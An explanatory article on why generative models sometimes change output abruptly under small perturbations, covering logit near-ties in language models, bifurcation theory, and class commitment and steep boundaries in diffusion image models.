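# Abrupt changes in the behavior of generative models under small input changes

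## What counts as an abrupt change, and the terms needed to describe it

Generative models are computer programs that produce text, images or other material after training on large collections of examples. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text, and an image model turns a written description into a picture. In both, a small change in the input usually produces a small change in the output, but sometimes it produces a large one. Changing one word in a prompt sometimes turns a refusal into a full reply, and a difference in the last digit of an internal calculation can lead to a very different paragraph.

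Abrupt changes are a problem for anyone who tests a model. Testers can try only a finite number of inputs, and they rely on the model's behavior changing gradually to infer what it does on the untried inputs in between.

A change in output counts as abrupt when it is out of proportion to its cause. The cause, called a *perturbation*, is a small, measured change to a prompt, to the random noise from which a picture starts, to a model's internal numbers, or to the format in which the computer stores them. The output may switch between distinct outcomes, such as a picture showing a cat instead of a dog. Or a quantity, such as the probability of a refusal, may rise steeply over a narrow range of perturbations and stay nearly flat on either side. In both cases, calling a perturbation small requires a way to measure its size, because changing one word in a thousand is a minor edit to a reader but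 can change the model's internal numbers substantially.

### From scores to text, and from noise to pictures

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model converts each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates an update to each vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions in the text (an operation called attention), and adds the update to the vector. The running total at each position is the *residual stream*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes it as a set of parallel channels, one per token, that every layer reads from and writes to.

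From the last vector in the text, the model calculates a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and the gap between the two highest is the *margin*. A formula called the softmax turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the *temperature*. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the top token. The program then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the top one, which is called *greedy decoding* and corresponds to the limit as T approaches zero. It appends the token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

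Diffusion models are a widely used kind of image generator. To build one, engineers add varying amounts of random noise to pictures and train a network to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it and repeats, often for some tens of steps. The network also receives the written description at each step. Some versions add no further randomness, so the description and the starting noise completely determine the picture. Others add a little fresh noise after each step.

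A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal vectors. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes probes as linear or logistic regressions that learn the direction along which a concept lies. A *steering vector* is a fixed vector that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to push the model toward a behavior. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) built one by averaging the model's vectors at a middle layer over eight philosophical sentences and over eight neutral ones, then subtracting one average from the other.

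*Activation patching* replaces a layer's internal vectors while a model processes one input with the vectors from a run on another input that differs in a controlled way. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) explains that if the swap brings back the other input's output, that layer matters causally. A probe gives weaker evidence about mechanism because it can pick up information that the model never uses.

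### Where a small difference can grow

Language models and diffusion models both repeat a step many times, and a small difference can grow or shrink at each repetition. In a language model, the repeated steps are the layers and, on a longer scale, the generated tokens. In a diffusion model, they are the denoising steps, each of which also runs through the network's layers.

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, divides the behavior of language models among three "clocks": layer time, training time and generation time. In layer time the rule is

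xˡ⁺¹ = xˡ + fˡ(xˡ)

where xˡ holds the residual stream at layer l and fˡ is that layer's update. In generation time each tick adds one token and contains a full run through the layers. Sudden changes during training, such as a skill that appears late in a training run, are a different subject, because there the model's weights themselves change.

A perturbation can change the values passed between a model's layers by any amount, but it changes the output text only if it changes which token is chosen. Under greedy decoding, the text stays exactly the same unless the perturbation changes the top token at some step, and from then on the model processes text that includes the different token.

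### Attractors, boundaries and bifurcations

The vocabulary for this comes from dynamical systems, the mathematics of things that change by a fixed rule. One small equation is enough to illustrate most of it. Let a number x change at the rate

h + rx − x³

and set h = 0 and r = 1. Wherever x starts, it drifts to +1 or to −1 and stays there, unless it starts at exactly 0. The two resting points are *attractors*, states to which the system settles. An attractor can also be a cycle, like a sentence that a language model repeats without end. The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting states that lead to it, so the basin of +1 is every positive number.

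The point 0 separates the basins and is a simple case of a *decision boundary*, the border between inputs or states that lead to different outcomes. Starting points of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost the same but end up 2 apart. For a language model under greedy decoding, the corresponding boundary consists of the internal states in which the top two logits are equal.

So far h and r have stayed fixed. A *bifurcation* is a change in the number or stability of the attractors as such a parameter passes a critical value. When h is 0 and r rises from below zero to above it, the single resting point at 0 becomes unstable, and two new stable ones appear at plus and minus the square root of r. This is a *pitchfork* bifurcation, in which one state splits evenly into two. Just after the split, a tiny push determines which branch the system takes.

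A *fold* occurs when a stable and an unstable state appear or vanish together. Suppose r = 1 and h increases slowly while x is at the left resting point. When h reaches about 0.385, this resting point meets the unstable point between the two basins and both vanish. The system then moves from near −0.58 to about 1.15. Lowering h a little does not bring it back, because the right resting point remains until h falls to −0.385.

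The *Lyapunov exponent* is the average rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. If a rule doubles the gap between them at every step, the exponent is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and a difference of one millionth grows to one after about 20 steps. A positive exponent in a system whose values stay bounded is a sign of chaos. Jones found chaos in language models fed their own averaged output.

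These terms fit real models only approximately. Attractors and Lyapunov exponents strictly describe long-run behavior, but a language model has between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights. Farid points out that one has to use finite-time versions of the classical notions in this setting. An attractor over layers then means that nearby vectors draw together within the layers available. Denoising has a similar limitation because it has a set number of steps and the noise level changes at each one. Generation can go on much longer, but the context grows with every token, so the system never returns to an earlier state. Describing a repetition loop as an attractor is therefore a claim about only the most recent tokens.

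### Steep slopes and discrete choices

In theory, much of a generative model's computation cannot jump. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the components of the transformer described above are smooth, its final vector is a real-analytic function of its input vectors. Real-analytic functions are continuous, so the change in the final vector can be made as small as one likes by making the change in the input vectors small enough. The proof treats each component as a smooth operation and uses the fact that a finite chain of such operations is also smooth. The paper also proves that two different prompts almost surely give different final vectors, so editing a prompt practically always changes this vector, though not necessarily by enough to matter.

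The theorem covers only dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights of each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token goes to only a few selected parts of a layer, and Jones notes that the output can jump where the selection changes. Computers also round numbers, so the function they actually compute has tiny steps. Finally, continuity gives no guarantee about edits to a prompt, because replacing one word with another is a change that can't be made arbitrarily small.

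In a dense model, an apparent jump comes from a very steep slope or from a discrete choice at the end. The *Lipschitz constant* measures steepness as the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over a region. The function 3x, for example, has a Lipschitz constant of 3. When one function feeds into another, the constant of the combined function is at most the product of their constants (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Thirty layers that each stretch differences by a factor of at most 1.5 could together stretch them by a factor of up to about 190,000.

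That figure is a loose upper bound. A model would reach it only if every layer stretched differences most in the direction the previous layer had stretched them. In the Pythia family of open models, Farid found that training makes individual layers stretch differences more but leaves the stretched directions of consecutive layers less aligned. Attention also complicates the bound, because it has a finite Lipschitz constant only over limited regions of inputs, not over all possible inputs.

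### Two tokens in a near tie

Suppose only two tokens have a real chance of coming next, and a perturbation changes the first token's logit lead over the second from 0.02 to −0.02. With two tokens, the softmax gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)), where g is the logit gap and T is the temperature. At temperature 1, this probability falls from 0.505 to 0.495. Luo and colleagues derive a maximum slope of 1/4 for this curve, which matches the drop of 0.01 for a 0.04 change in the gap.

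The same perturbation has different effects at other temperatures. Dividing the gap by T gives the curve a maximum slope of 1/(4T), which increases as the temperature falls.

| Temperature | Probability before | Probability after | Share of random draws that switch token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 76% |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 100% |

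The last column assumes that both runs use the same random number to pick the token. At temperature 1, the perturbation would then leave the token unchanged 99 times out of 100, while under greedy decoding it changes the token every time. The network's calculation and the shift in the logits are the same in every row, and only the rule for turning logits into a token differs.

The model then continues from a context that includes the switched token. A difference of 0.04 in one score has changed one word, and it may change the rest of the passage.

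*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives the exact condition for a switch when there are more than two candidates. The perturbation must raise some rival's logit, relative to the leading token's, by more than the gap between them. A perturbation that raises all the logits equally never causes a switch, however large it is.

Near ties are a minority of cases but not rare. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and Kumar R (2026) measured them in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, on arithmetic problems and school science questions. The median margin was 3.12, far too wide for a small change to close, but 8.1% of positions had a margin of 0.25 or less. They also ran the model with greedy decoding in several mathematically identical ways that differ only in rounding. The outputs diverged 296 times, always at a position where the margin was 0.375 or less. For instance, after "Two-thirds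 of the remainder are to", one run continued with "her" and another with "family".

A model's output can change in wording without changing its answer. Khan and Kumar R compared 192 pairs of outputs to multiple-choice questions, where the two outputs differed in wording and both named an option. The option changed in only 2 pairs. The sample came from one small model and short outputs, so the rate may not hold elsewhere, but the result is a good reason to measure changes of wording and changes of outcome separately.

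### Three events that share a name

Writers on AI often call any sharp change a phase transition. In physics, the term means an abrupt change in the large-scale behavior of a system with many interacting parts, such as the sudden drop in water's density when it boils (*Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, 2024). Strictly, the change is sharp only in the limit of an infinitely large system. Finite systems change smoothly, though sometimes very fast, as *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) states. Other papers use the term more loosely. For example, *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) applies it to a boundary, located on a finite grid of tasks, beyond which AI agents stop succeeding reliably.

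The loose usage does no great harm until someone wants to know why a change happened. Then it hides a difference between three events.

**Crossing an existing boundary.** The attractors and basins stay the same, and something pushes the state from one basin into another. In the equation above, that means moving x from −0.1 to 0.1 while h and r stay fixed. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) calls this shock tipping, and its examples include the asteroid that struck the Earth about 65 million years ago. But the push only has to exceed the distance to the boundary, which was tiny in the two-token example.

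A **bifurcation** occurs when a change in a parameter makes attractors appear, vanish or lose their stability. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, treat bifurcations as a separate category in their account of sudden climate change. Candidate parameters in generative models include the temperature and the strength of a steering vector. To test for a bifurcation, an experimenter can start many runs from different states on each side of the suspected critical value and see where they settle. If both sides have the same attractors, no bifurcation occurred between them.

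A **random jump** happens when chance moves the system into another basin, with the parameters fixed and no outside push. Ashwin and colleagues call this noise-induced tipping. A language model at a temperature above zero can jump this way at any token, which is why the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. It is also why a model sometimes breaks out of a repetition loop. Such escapes become rarer as the temperature falls, and greedy decoding rules out random jumps entirely.

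Both taxonomies come from work on climate and ecosystems, and applying them to generative models takes some judgment. The same change in wording can fall under different headings, because the text acts as a parameter throughout a diffusion model's run but is the starting state of a language model. Hastings and colleagues warn that real cases usually mix several mechanisms. For example, noise tips a system more easily when it is close to a fold.

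The possible warning signs depend on the kind of abrupt change. Before a bifurcation, a system's fluctuations around its resting state may change measurably, and climate researchers have tried to use this for prediction. Ashwin and colleagues report the objection that such methods are not always reliable, since noise can tip a system without a bifurcation. Before a boundary crossing, the useful quantity is the distance to the boundary, which the margin roughly measures for a single token. Even complete knowledge of the model's internal state gives only a probability of a random jump.

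## How an image model settles on one kind of picture while removing noise

At the start of a diffusion model's run, the picture can still become almost anything, but by the end it shows something specific, such as a horse. The amount of remaining noise acts as a bifurcation parameter. As it falls, new attractors appear, and each run ends at one of them. Physicists call this symmetry breaking when the starting state favors none of the outcomes. Biroli and colleagues use the term speciation. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (Lu and Tang, 2026) describes speciation as the time when a run commits to a class of pictures, such as cats or dogs.

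### A data set with only two pictures

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, solved the simplest case exactly. Each "picture" is a single number, and the training data contain only −1 and +1, equally often. A noisy picture is the original number multiplied by a signal level θ, plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 − θ². Generation runs from θ = 0, where only noise is left, to θ = 1, where the picture is clean.

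At signal level θ, the noisy data form two bell curves centered at θ and −θ. The sampler, which is the program that removes the noise, moves x toward values that are more likely under these curves. It also undoes the shrinking by θ and adds a little fresh noise at each step. Apart from the fresh noise, x moves as if rolling downhill on the potential

u(x) = −β [ x²/4 + log( exp(−(x − θ)²/(2(1 − θ²))) + exp(−(x + θ)²/(2(1 − θ²))) ) ]

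where β is a positive number that sets the speed. The potential is symmetric, so x = 0 is always a resting point. Its stability depends on the second derivative there:

u″(0) = −β [ 1/2 + (2θ² − 1)/(1 − θ²)² ]

When θ is near 0, the bracket is about −1/2 and the second derivative is positive, so 0 lies at the bottom of a valley. The second derivative is zero when θ⁴ + 2θ² − 1 = 0, which gives θ² = √2 − 1, or θ ≈ 0.644. Above this value, 0 becomes the top of a ridge with a new valley on each side, a change called a pitchfork bifurcation. The valleys move toward −1 and +1 as the noise disappears.

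Raya and Ambrogioni conclude that the outcome depends almost entirely on the noise the sampler adds near the critical value. Earlier, the single valley pulls x back to 0 after any random push. Much later, x is in one of the two valleys, and a random push moves it away from the bottom only briefly. Near the critical value, x is close to a resting point that is losing its stability, so a small push to one side can grow. *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (Ambrogioni, 2023) showed that a version of this example obeys the same equation as a simple model of a magnet. At the critical point, the response to a small push becomes infinite.

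The value 0.644, where the center loses stability, depends on the sampler as well as on the data and the noise. Causin and Marta (2026), in *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models*, distinguish this loss of stability from the split in the noisy data themselves, where the single hump in the distribution becomes two. In the two-picture example, their formulas put the split at θ ≈ 0.707, which depends only on the data and the noise. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the center of this example repels nearby runs from the start, though only weakly at first.

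### A late start on real pictures

If the early steps only pull runs back to the center, a model should be able to skip them. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on models trained on five sets of small pictures, including handwritten digits, faces and photographs of objects. A normal run starts at noise level 1,000. They started at lower levels, down to 50, but still from ordinary Gaussian noise. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better.

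In all five sets, delaying the start up to a certain point left quality nearly constant and sometimes improved it. Delaying it further made quality sharply worse.

This was the first evidence that trained models behave like the two-picture example, but it is indirect. A late start from pure noise would also reduce quality at some point if structure built up gradually, because pure noise lacks the structure that half-finished pictures have by then. Raya and Ambrogioni therefore examined the potential directly, along curves connecting two generated pictures. It had one valley at high noise and two at low noise, as the theory predicts. However, these splits came well after the noise level at which a late start began to reduce quality. This suggests that a run passes through several transitions, with an early one affecting the whole set of pictures and later ones separating individual pictures.

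They also used the result to make generation faster. They started denoising late, just before the instability, and replaced the ordinary starting noise with Gaussian noise that had the same mean and covariance as training pictures noised to that level. With five denoising steps on a set of small face pictures, this improved the FID from 40.92 to 14.79. On a set of larger face pictures, an ordinary five-step sampler produced too many white faces, and the late start restored some of the variety. This fits the theory, because when a sampler uses few steps, each one is too large for the critical period.

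### Why one class usually appears before the other

A pitchfork requires exact symmetry, but two classes of real pictures are never mirror images, and one may be more common or more varied than the other. Causin and Marta prove that without exact symmetry the typical transition is a fold. In a fold, the original hump drifts toward one class, and a separate hump for the other appears later.

Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, describes both cases with one formula. Let m measure how much a noisy picture resembles class A rather than class B, scaled so that the average A has m = 1 and the average B has m = −1. Let f(m) be the slope of the logarithm of m's distribution across many noisy pictures. Near the split,

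f(m) = h + am − bm³

This equation has the same form as the one used earlier to introduce bifurcations. The number a grows as noise is removed, b keeps the humps a finite distance apart, and h measures how uneven the split is. A hump lies where f changes from positive to negative. If h is positive, the hump for class A exists from the start.

The second hump appears where f first touches zero on the other side. At that point both f(m) and its derivative a − 3bm² are zero. Eliminating m gives

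4a³ = 27bh²

A typical value of h for pairs of classes in Khilar's data is 0.08, and a typical value of b for pairs of handwritten digits is 0.3. With these values, the second class appears when a reaches about 0.235. Its hump forms at m ≈ −0.51, while the existing hump is at m ≈ 1.02. If h were 0, the split would happen at a = 0.

A 54-to-46 imbalance between two otherwise identical classes would produce an h of 0.08, so even a slight imbalance gives one class an early advantage.

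Causin and Marta checked the theory on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They found that pairs of classes split through folds, and that a pitchfork appeared only after they made the data symmetric. They also found that, to a first approximation, the only part of a network's error that affects a split is the part along the direction separating the two classes. Some small networks failed to separate the classes at all even though their overall error was small, so a low average error is weak evidence that a model makes this choice correctly.

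### Restarting half-finished pictures

Sclocchi and colleagues added noise to finished pictures and then removed it to find out when a picture's class is settled. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), the probability that the class changed showed a sharp transition as the noise level rose, while low-level features varied smoothly. Li and Chen study *critical windows*, short periods of denoising when a specific feature of the final picture is determined.

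Khilar measured these choices in runs of EDM, an NVIDIA image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny color pictures in ten classes. He generated 320 pictures and paused each one at 12 noise levels. From every paused picture, he restarted generation 12 times with different random noise, making 46,080 restarts in total. A separate classifier with 98.4% accuracy labeled the results.

The probability that a restart ends in a given class is called the *committor*, a term from the study of rare transitions in chemistry and physics. If 6 of 12 restarts end as a horse and 6 as a deer, the picture's class is still undecided. Khilar counted a choice as settled at a given noise level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts agreed with the original picture's outcome at that level and at every lower level.

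The model settled on either a vehicle or an animal once the noise fell below a median level of 2.4, and on the exact class below 1.1. These levels are standard deviations of the noise, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. At 2.4, the noise is larger than the full range from black to white, so the picture still looks like static when the model settles on a vehicle or an animal.

Khilar also compared pairs of classes by pooling the restarts from all pictures that ended in either class of a pair. He counted a pair as settled once the share of restarts that landed in the other class stayed below a threshold. The noise level at which a pair settles depends on the threshold, but coarse choices settled first under all three thresholds he tried.

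| Largest share allowed in the other class | Vehicle or animal | Which vehicle | Which animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| 20% | 5.29 | 4.01 | 3.02 |

The model settled between a vehicle and an animal at about twice the noise level at which it settled between two animals, with a ratio between 1.8 and 2.5. The ratio is approximate because the noise levels in the experiment were a factor of about 1.5 apart. The sample was also small, with only about 14 pictures of deer, the rarest class, out of 320.

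### One picture and the whole population

Restarting takes a lot of computation, and looking at many noisy pictures together takes less. For each pair of classes, Khilar used a classifier's scores as the measure m and recorded the noise level at which the distribution of m split from one hump into two. This put the pairs in a similar order to the restarts, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.88. Predictions calculated from simple statistics, namely each class's average picture and the covariance of its pixels, also had a correlation of 0.89 with the noise levels of the splits. Ambrogioni reports that Biroli and colleagues had likewise predicted splits between classes from the covariance of the data.

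The method that needs less computation gives unreliable timing, because where a split appears depends on the scale used to measure resemblance. Compressing the classifier's scores with a standard S-shaped function moved the splits by a median factor of 4.5. On the original scale, vehicle-and-animal pairs split at 5.8 times the noise level of animal pairs, but the restarts gave a ratio of only about 2.

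The difference between a population and a single picture is clearest in the two-picture example. Khilar proves that if a model is perfect and its sampler adds fresh noise, the committor equals the probability of each class given the noisy picture. For data at −1 and +1, the chance that a run now at x will end at +1 is therefore

q(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2θx/(1 − θ²)))

The distribution of runs splits into two peaks at θ ≈ 0.707, but the chance that a run at a given x ends at +1 does not jump there. At the split, a run at x = 0.707 already has an 88% chance of ending at +1, and a run at x = 0 has a 50% chance.

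Sensitivity to small changes therefore depends on the committor. Its slope measures how much a small change in a half-finished picture affects the chance of each outcome, whereas the shape of the population does not directly describe any one picture. The slope is steepest at x = 0, the boundary between the two outcomes. The table gives the effect of moving a run from x = 0 to x = 0.01 and the share of runs near the boundary.

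| Signal level θ | Increase in the chance of ending at +1 | Share of runs within 0.1 of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 percentage points | 8% |
| 0.644 | 0.5 percentage points | 7% |
| 0.9 | 2.4 percentage points | 2% |
| 0.99 | 23 percentage points | almost none |

The boundary between kinds of picture gets sharper as the noise disappears, but fewer runs remain close to it. Small changes matter for many runs only in the middle of the process, when the boundary is already fairly sharp and a good share of runs are still near it. A rare run that stays near the boundary until late is extremely sensitive to small changes.

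*The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics* (2026) defines commitment in a single run as the point at which the current state makes the outcome highly predictable. In a trained two-dimensional toy model, 770 of 1,500 runs ended on one branch of the data and 730 on the other. The border between them was blurred at first and sharpened gradually as the noise fell.

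These probabilities apply to samplers that add fresh noise. In samplers that don't, the starting noise determines the outcome, so the question is how similar two samples of starting noise can be and still give different pictures.

### Class proportions and a late model

A trained model can also produce classes in different proportions from its training data. Khilar found that EDM generated horses and automobiles too often and birds and deer too rarely. This changes h in the fold equation, which changes the noise level at which the second class of a pair appears. At first, the imbalance in the model's splits seemed almost unrelated to the imbalance in the data, with a correlation of 0.11.

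To see whether the proportions explained this, Khilar reweighted the real pictures so that each class counted as often as the model drew it. The correlation rose to 0.974, about the same as between two halves of the real data. He then steered the sampler toward the real data's proportions, which raised the correlation with the original data to 0.89 with no loss of picture quality. The model's classes split at a noise level about 11% higher than those in the reweighted data, a small difference that remained unexplained.

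Some of the imbalance came from the sampler. Running the same network with a coarse 256-step sampler roughly doubled it.

In DDPM, an older model from 2020, frogs made up 19% of the pictures. Even after Khilar corrected for such proportions, the model's classes split about 20% too late, at 0.80 times the noise level at which the real data's classes split (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93). Khilar attributes the delay to learned classes that are too broad and overlap too much. To check that his method could detect such errors, he deliberately distorted real data and found that even slight distortions within the classes shifted the timing.

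The 20% figure comes from the splits in the population, not from restarts. The dependence on scale is less of a problem here, because Khilar measured the model and the data on the same scale. But the result doesn't show how much longer any single DDPM picture takes to settle on one kind.

### Looking for the transition inside the network

Detecting a choice through restarts requires the model to finish many pictures, but a useful warning sign would have to be available during a single run. Khilar compared the committors with the predictions of a separate classifier trained on noisy pictures. On average the two agreed well at every noise level, which shows that the noisy picture itself contains most of the information about the choice. Because the classifier is not part of the image model, the comparison does not show whether the choice can also be detected from the model's own calculations.

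A model's response to its instructions may show when it settles on one kind of picture. In a method called guidance, many image models calculate each denoising step twice, once with the class label or description and once without it, and then amplify the difference. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, measured this difference throughout the process. They also added noise to finished pictures and removed it without a label, then compared the noise level at which the pictures changed class with their measurements of the difference.

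Time is measured here from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise. In DiT-XL, which generates pictures from class labels, the internal difference was largest near 0.2, but finished pictures began to change class near 0.5. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the label for only a short part of the run, errors were fewest near 0.4, which is also earlier in generation than 0.2. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which generates pictures from written descriptions, both the largest internal difference and the change of class occurred close to 1.

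So the signal identified the right period in one model and missed it in the other. Zhang and colleagues interpret the mismatch to mean that DiT-XL unnecessarily keeps relying on the label after the class is settled. Alternatively, the size of the difference may be a poor measure of its influence on the outcome. In either case, anyone using the signal as a warning sign would first have to check it against finished pictures from the same model.

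Zhang and colleagues also found that the models needed information from distant parts of the picture at about the same time as they needed the label. *How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) offers an explanation for how such large-scale structure forms, using a simplified model in which each pixel responds only to its neighbors. As the noise falls in this model, the force that flattens broad light and dark patterns weakens and then reverses, so the patterns begin to grow across the whole picture.

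Ambrogioni looked for this weakening in trained networks by calculating how strongly the denoising step responds to small wave-like changes in the picture, from broad waves to fine ones. The response to broad waves weakened at about the time large-scale structure appeared, both in a network trained on clothing pictures and in EDM2, a much larger model trained on photographs. This weakening can be measured directly from the network's calculations, without finished pictures.

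Ambrogioni then tested whether the period mattered. For ten classes of photographs, he gave EDM2 a short, strong pulse of guidance either at the estimated critical noise level or at a random one. Pulses at the critical level produced pictures that matched their class better in almost every case. This shows that guidance works better at the critical level than at an average one, but not that the critical level is the best. He also estimated a single critical level from runs across all the classes, so the method can estimate when choices tend to happen but can't identify which pictures are close to a boundary. He notes that these changes are not phase transitions in the strict sense.

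A model may also have to settle two things at once. In *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models to draw two digits side by side, then asked for pairs missing from the training data, such as a 2 next to an 8. They calculated each step either with both labels together or separately for each digit. Separate calculations worked better but took more computing. In a diffusion model, using them at every step reduced the number of wrong pictures from 323 to 171.

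Most of the benefit came from a short period. Using separate calculations only in the first 15% of the run raised the diffusion model's accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from 87.2%. In flow matching, a related method that moves from noise to picture without adding fresh noise, the best period was later, between 10% and 25% of the run. The gain was only 1.1 points, from 94.2%, so the evidence for a distinct period is weaker.

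One can also measure the gap between the two calculations while the picture is forming. Doan and colleagues, though, looked for the best period by trying different ones and counting the errors in the finished pictures. They did not test whether a large gap during a run predicts wrong digits in that run's picture.

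## Two nearly identical starting points that give different pictures

If a sampler adds no fresh noise, an experimenter can keep the written description fixed, change the starting noise slightly and see how much the picture changes. Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, ran this test on a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open image model. Within large regions of starting noises, small changes altered the picture gradually. At the boundaries between regions, a change of 0.00001 could turn a lion into a mountain.

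### A map of starting noises

A starting noise is a list of thousands of random numbers, too many to map completely. Lobashev and colleagues drew three of them, z₀, z₁ and z₂, and generated pictures only from mixtures:

z = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀) + β(z₂ − z₀)

Since α and β run from 0 to 1, each mixture is a point in a square. The researchers rescaled every mixture so that its overall size matched that of ordinary Gaussian noise. They did this for three sets of starting noises and made 60,000 pictures for each set, using 50 denoising steps and the prompt "High quality picture, 4k, detailed". This prompt names no subject, so the subject depended on the starting noise.

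The squares divided into regions with distinct content, which the paper calls phases. The researchers then repeatedly magnified one boundary. Even where the coordinates of neighboring pictures differed by only 0.00001, lions and mountains appeared next to each other, with no clean line between them.

### Turning similarity between pictures into a measure of sensitivity

To locate boundaries across a whole square, Lobashev and colleagues estimated the *Fisher metric*, which measures how distinguishable the outputs of two nearby settings are. For a small move d in a given direction, the statistical difference between the outputs is about gd²/2, where g is the metric in that direction. Where g is large, a small move changes the output a lot.

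They recovered the metric in four steps:

1. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, converts each picture into a vector. Pictures with similar content have vectors that lie close together.
2. For any given picture, every point in the square receives a weight. The weight falls as the distance between that point's picture and the given one grows, and all the weights add up to 1. They estimate which points could have produced the picture.
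3. A small network learns a surface over the square, called log Z. A formula turns the surface into predicted weights, and training adjusts the surface until these match the weights from step 2.
4. The curvature of the finished surface, meaning its second derivatives, is the metric.

Inside a region, the surface has a nearly constant slope. At a boundary the slope changes abruptly.

The method had smaller errors than two alternatives on a standard model of a magnet. But its mathematical justification requires a smooth metric, and Lobashev and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is not smooth at the boundaries. The method is therefore better at locating the boundaries than at measuring how steep they are.

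The boundaries also depend on comparing pictures by their content. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a network that worked directly from pixels, the surface became smooth. That network could recover the exact coordinates of each picture, so it distinguished between two slightly different lions just as it did between a lion and a mountain.

### Why the map has to be steep

The two-picture example from the previous section shows why such boundaries exist. Suppose the data form two bell curves centered at −1 and +1, each with standard deviation s. A deterministic sampler moves each starting number smoothly to a final number. On a line, two smooth paths can't pass each other, so the numbers stay in order. A starting number with 30% of the noise below it must therefore end where 30% of the data lie below it.

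This rule fixes the whole map. Its slope at any start is the density of the starting noise there divided by the density of the data at the destination. At the midpoint, the first density is 1/√(2π) and the second is exp(−1/(2s²))/(s√(2π)), which gives

slope = s · exp(1/(2s²))

The slope is large because data are rare between the two peaks, so a tiny range of starting points has to stretch across the whole gap. For three widths, the table shows the slope and the final distance between two runs that start 0.00001 apart on either side of the midpoint.

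| Width s | Slope at the midpoint | Final distance between the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.00004 |
| 0.2 | 54,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 |

At a width of 0.1, the two runs end up separated by more than half the distance between the peaks. This is far less than expected from the slope alone, because the map is that steep only over a tiny interval. Only about 4 in a million random starts fall within the 0.00001 interval around the midpoint.

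Lobashev and colleagues describe the Lipschitz constant at the boundaries as divergent. They support this by calculating how fast neighboring runs separate at the midpoint in the last instant of denoising. That rate grows without limit as the width s approaches zero, but for any positive s both the rate and the total slope are finite. *Regularity of the score function in generative models* (2025) proves a finite Lipschitz constant for a broad class of sufficiently regular data distributions. An infinite slope would require a gap in the data, with no possible pictures between lions and mountains. Even then, a smooth network that runs for 50 steps could only approximate the jump with a very steep slope.

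In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022) prove that a generator that makes a picture in a single pass also needs a steep map, meaning one with a large Lipschitz constant, to reproduce well-separated kinds of data. In their experiments, diffusion models did not have this limitation. This is consistent with the calculation above, because a diffusion model can build a steep map out of many gentle steps. Fifty steps that each stretch differences by a factor of about 1.24 produce a total slope of about 50,000.

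*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) compared the standard versions of two image models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with fast versions adapted to generate pictures in only a few steps. It measured how strongly individual denoising calculations respond to small changes in the noisy picture. In the fast versions, the response was especially strong early in the run, when noise levels are high. *Irregularities of Latent Space Geometry in Diffusion Models* extends the evidence that small changes in the starting point can greatly change the picture from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to newer models, including Wan2.1 and Z-Image Turbo.

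### The claim that the boundary is a fractal

Lobashev and colleagues call the boundary a fractal, a shape with similar detail at every magnification. They report such patterns at spacings from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁸, which they give as the accuracy of half-precision (16-bit) numbers.

In the simple theory, with two classes on a line, the runs stay in order, so there is exactly one boundary point. With more dimensions the boundary can bend and fold, but a smooth flow still limits its shape. *MOSS* (2026), a paper on robot control, shows that if the flow's velocity has a bounded slope, the distance between two runs can grow or shrink only by a bounded factor. Such a map can't turn a smooth border between finished pictures into a true fractal among starting noises. If the factor is in the tens of thousands, though, the boundary could fold tightly enough to look fractal over a wide range of magnifications.

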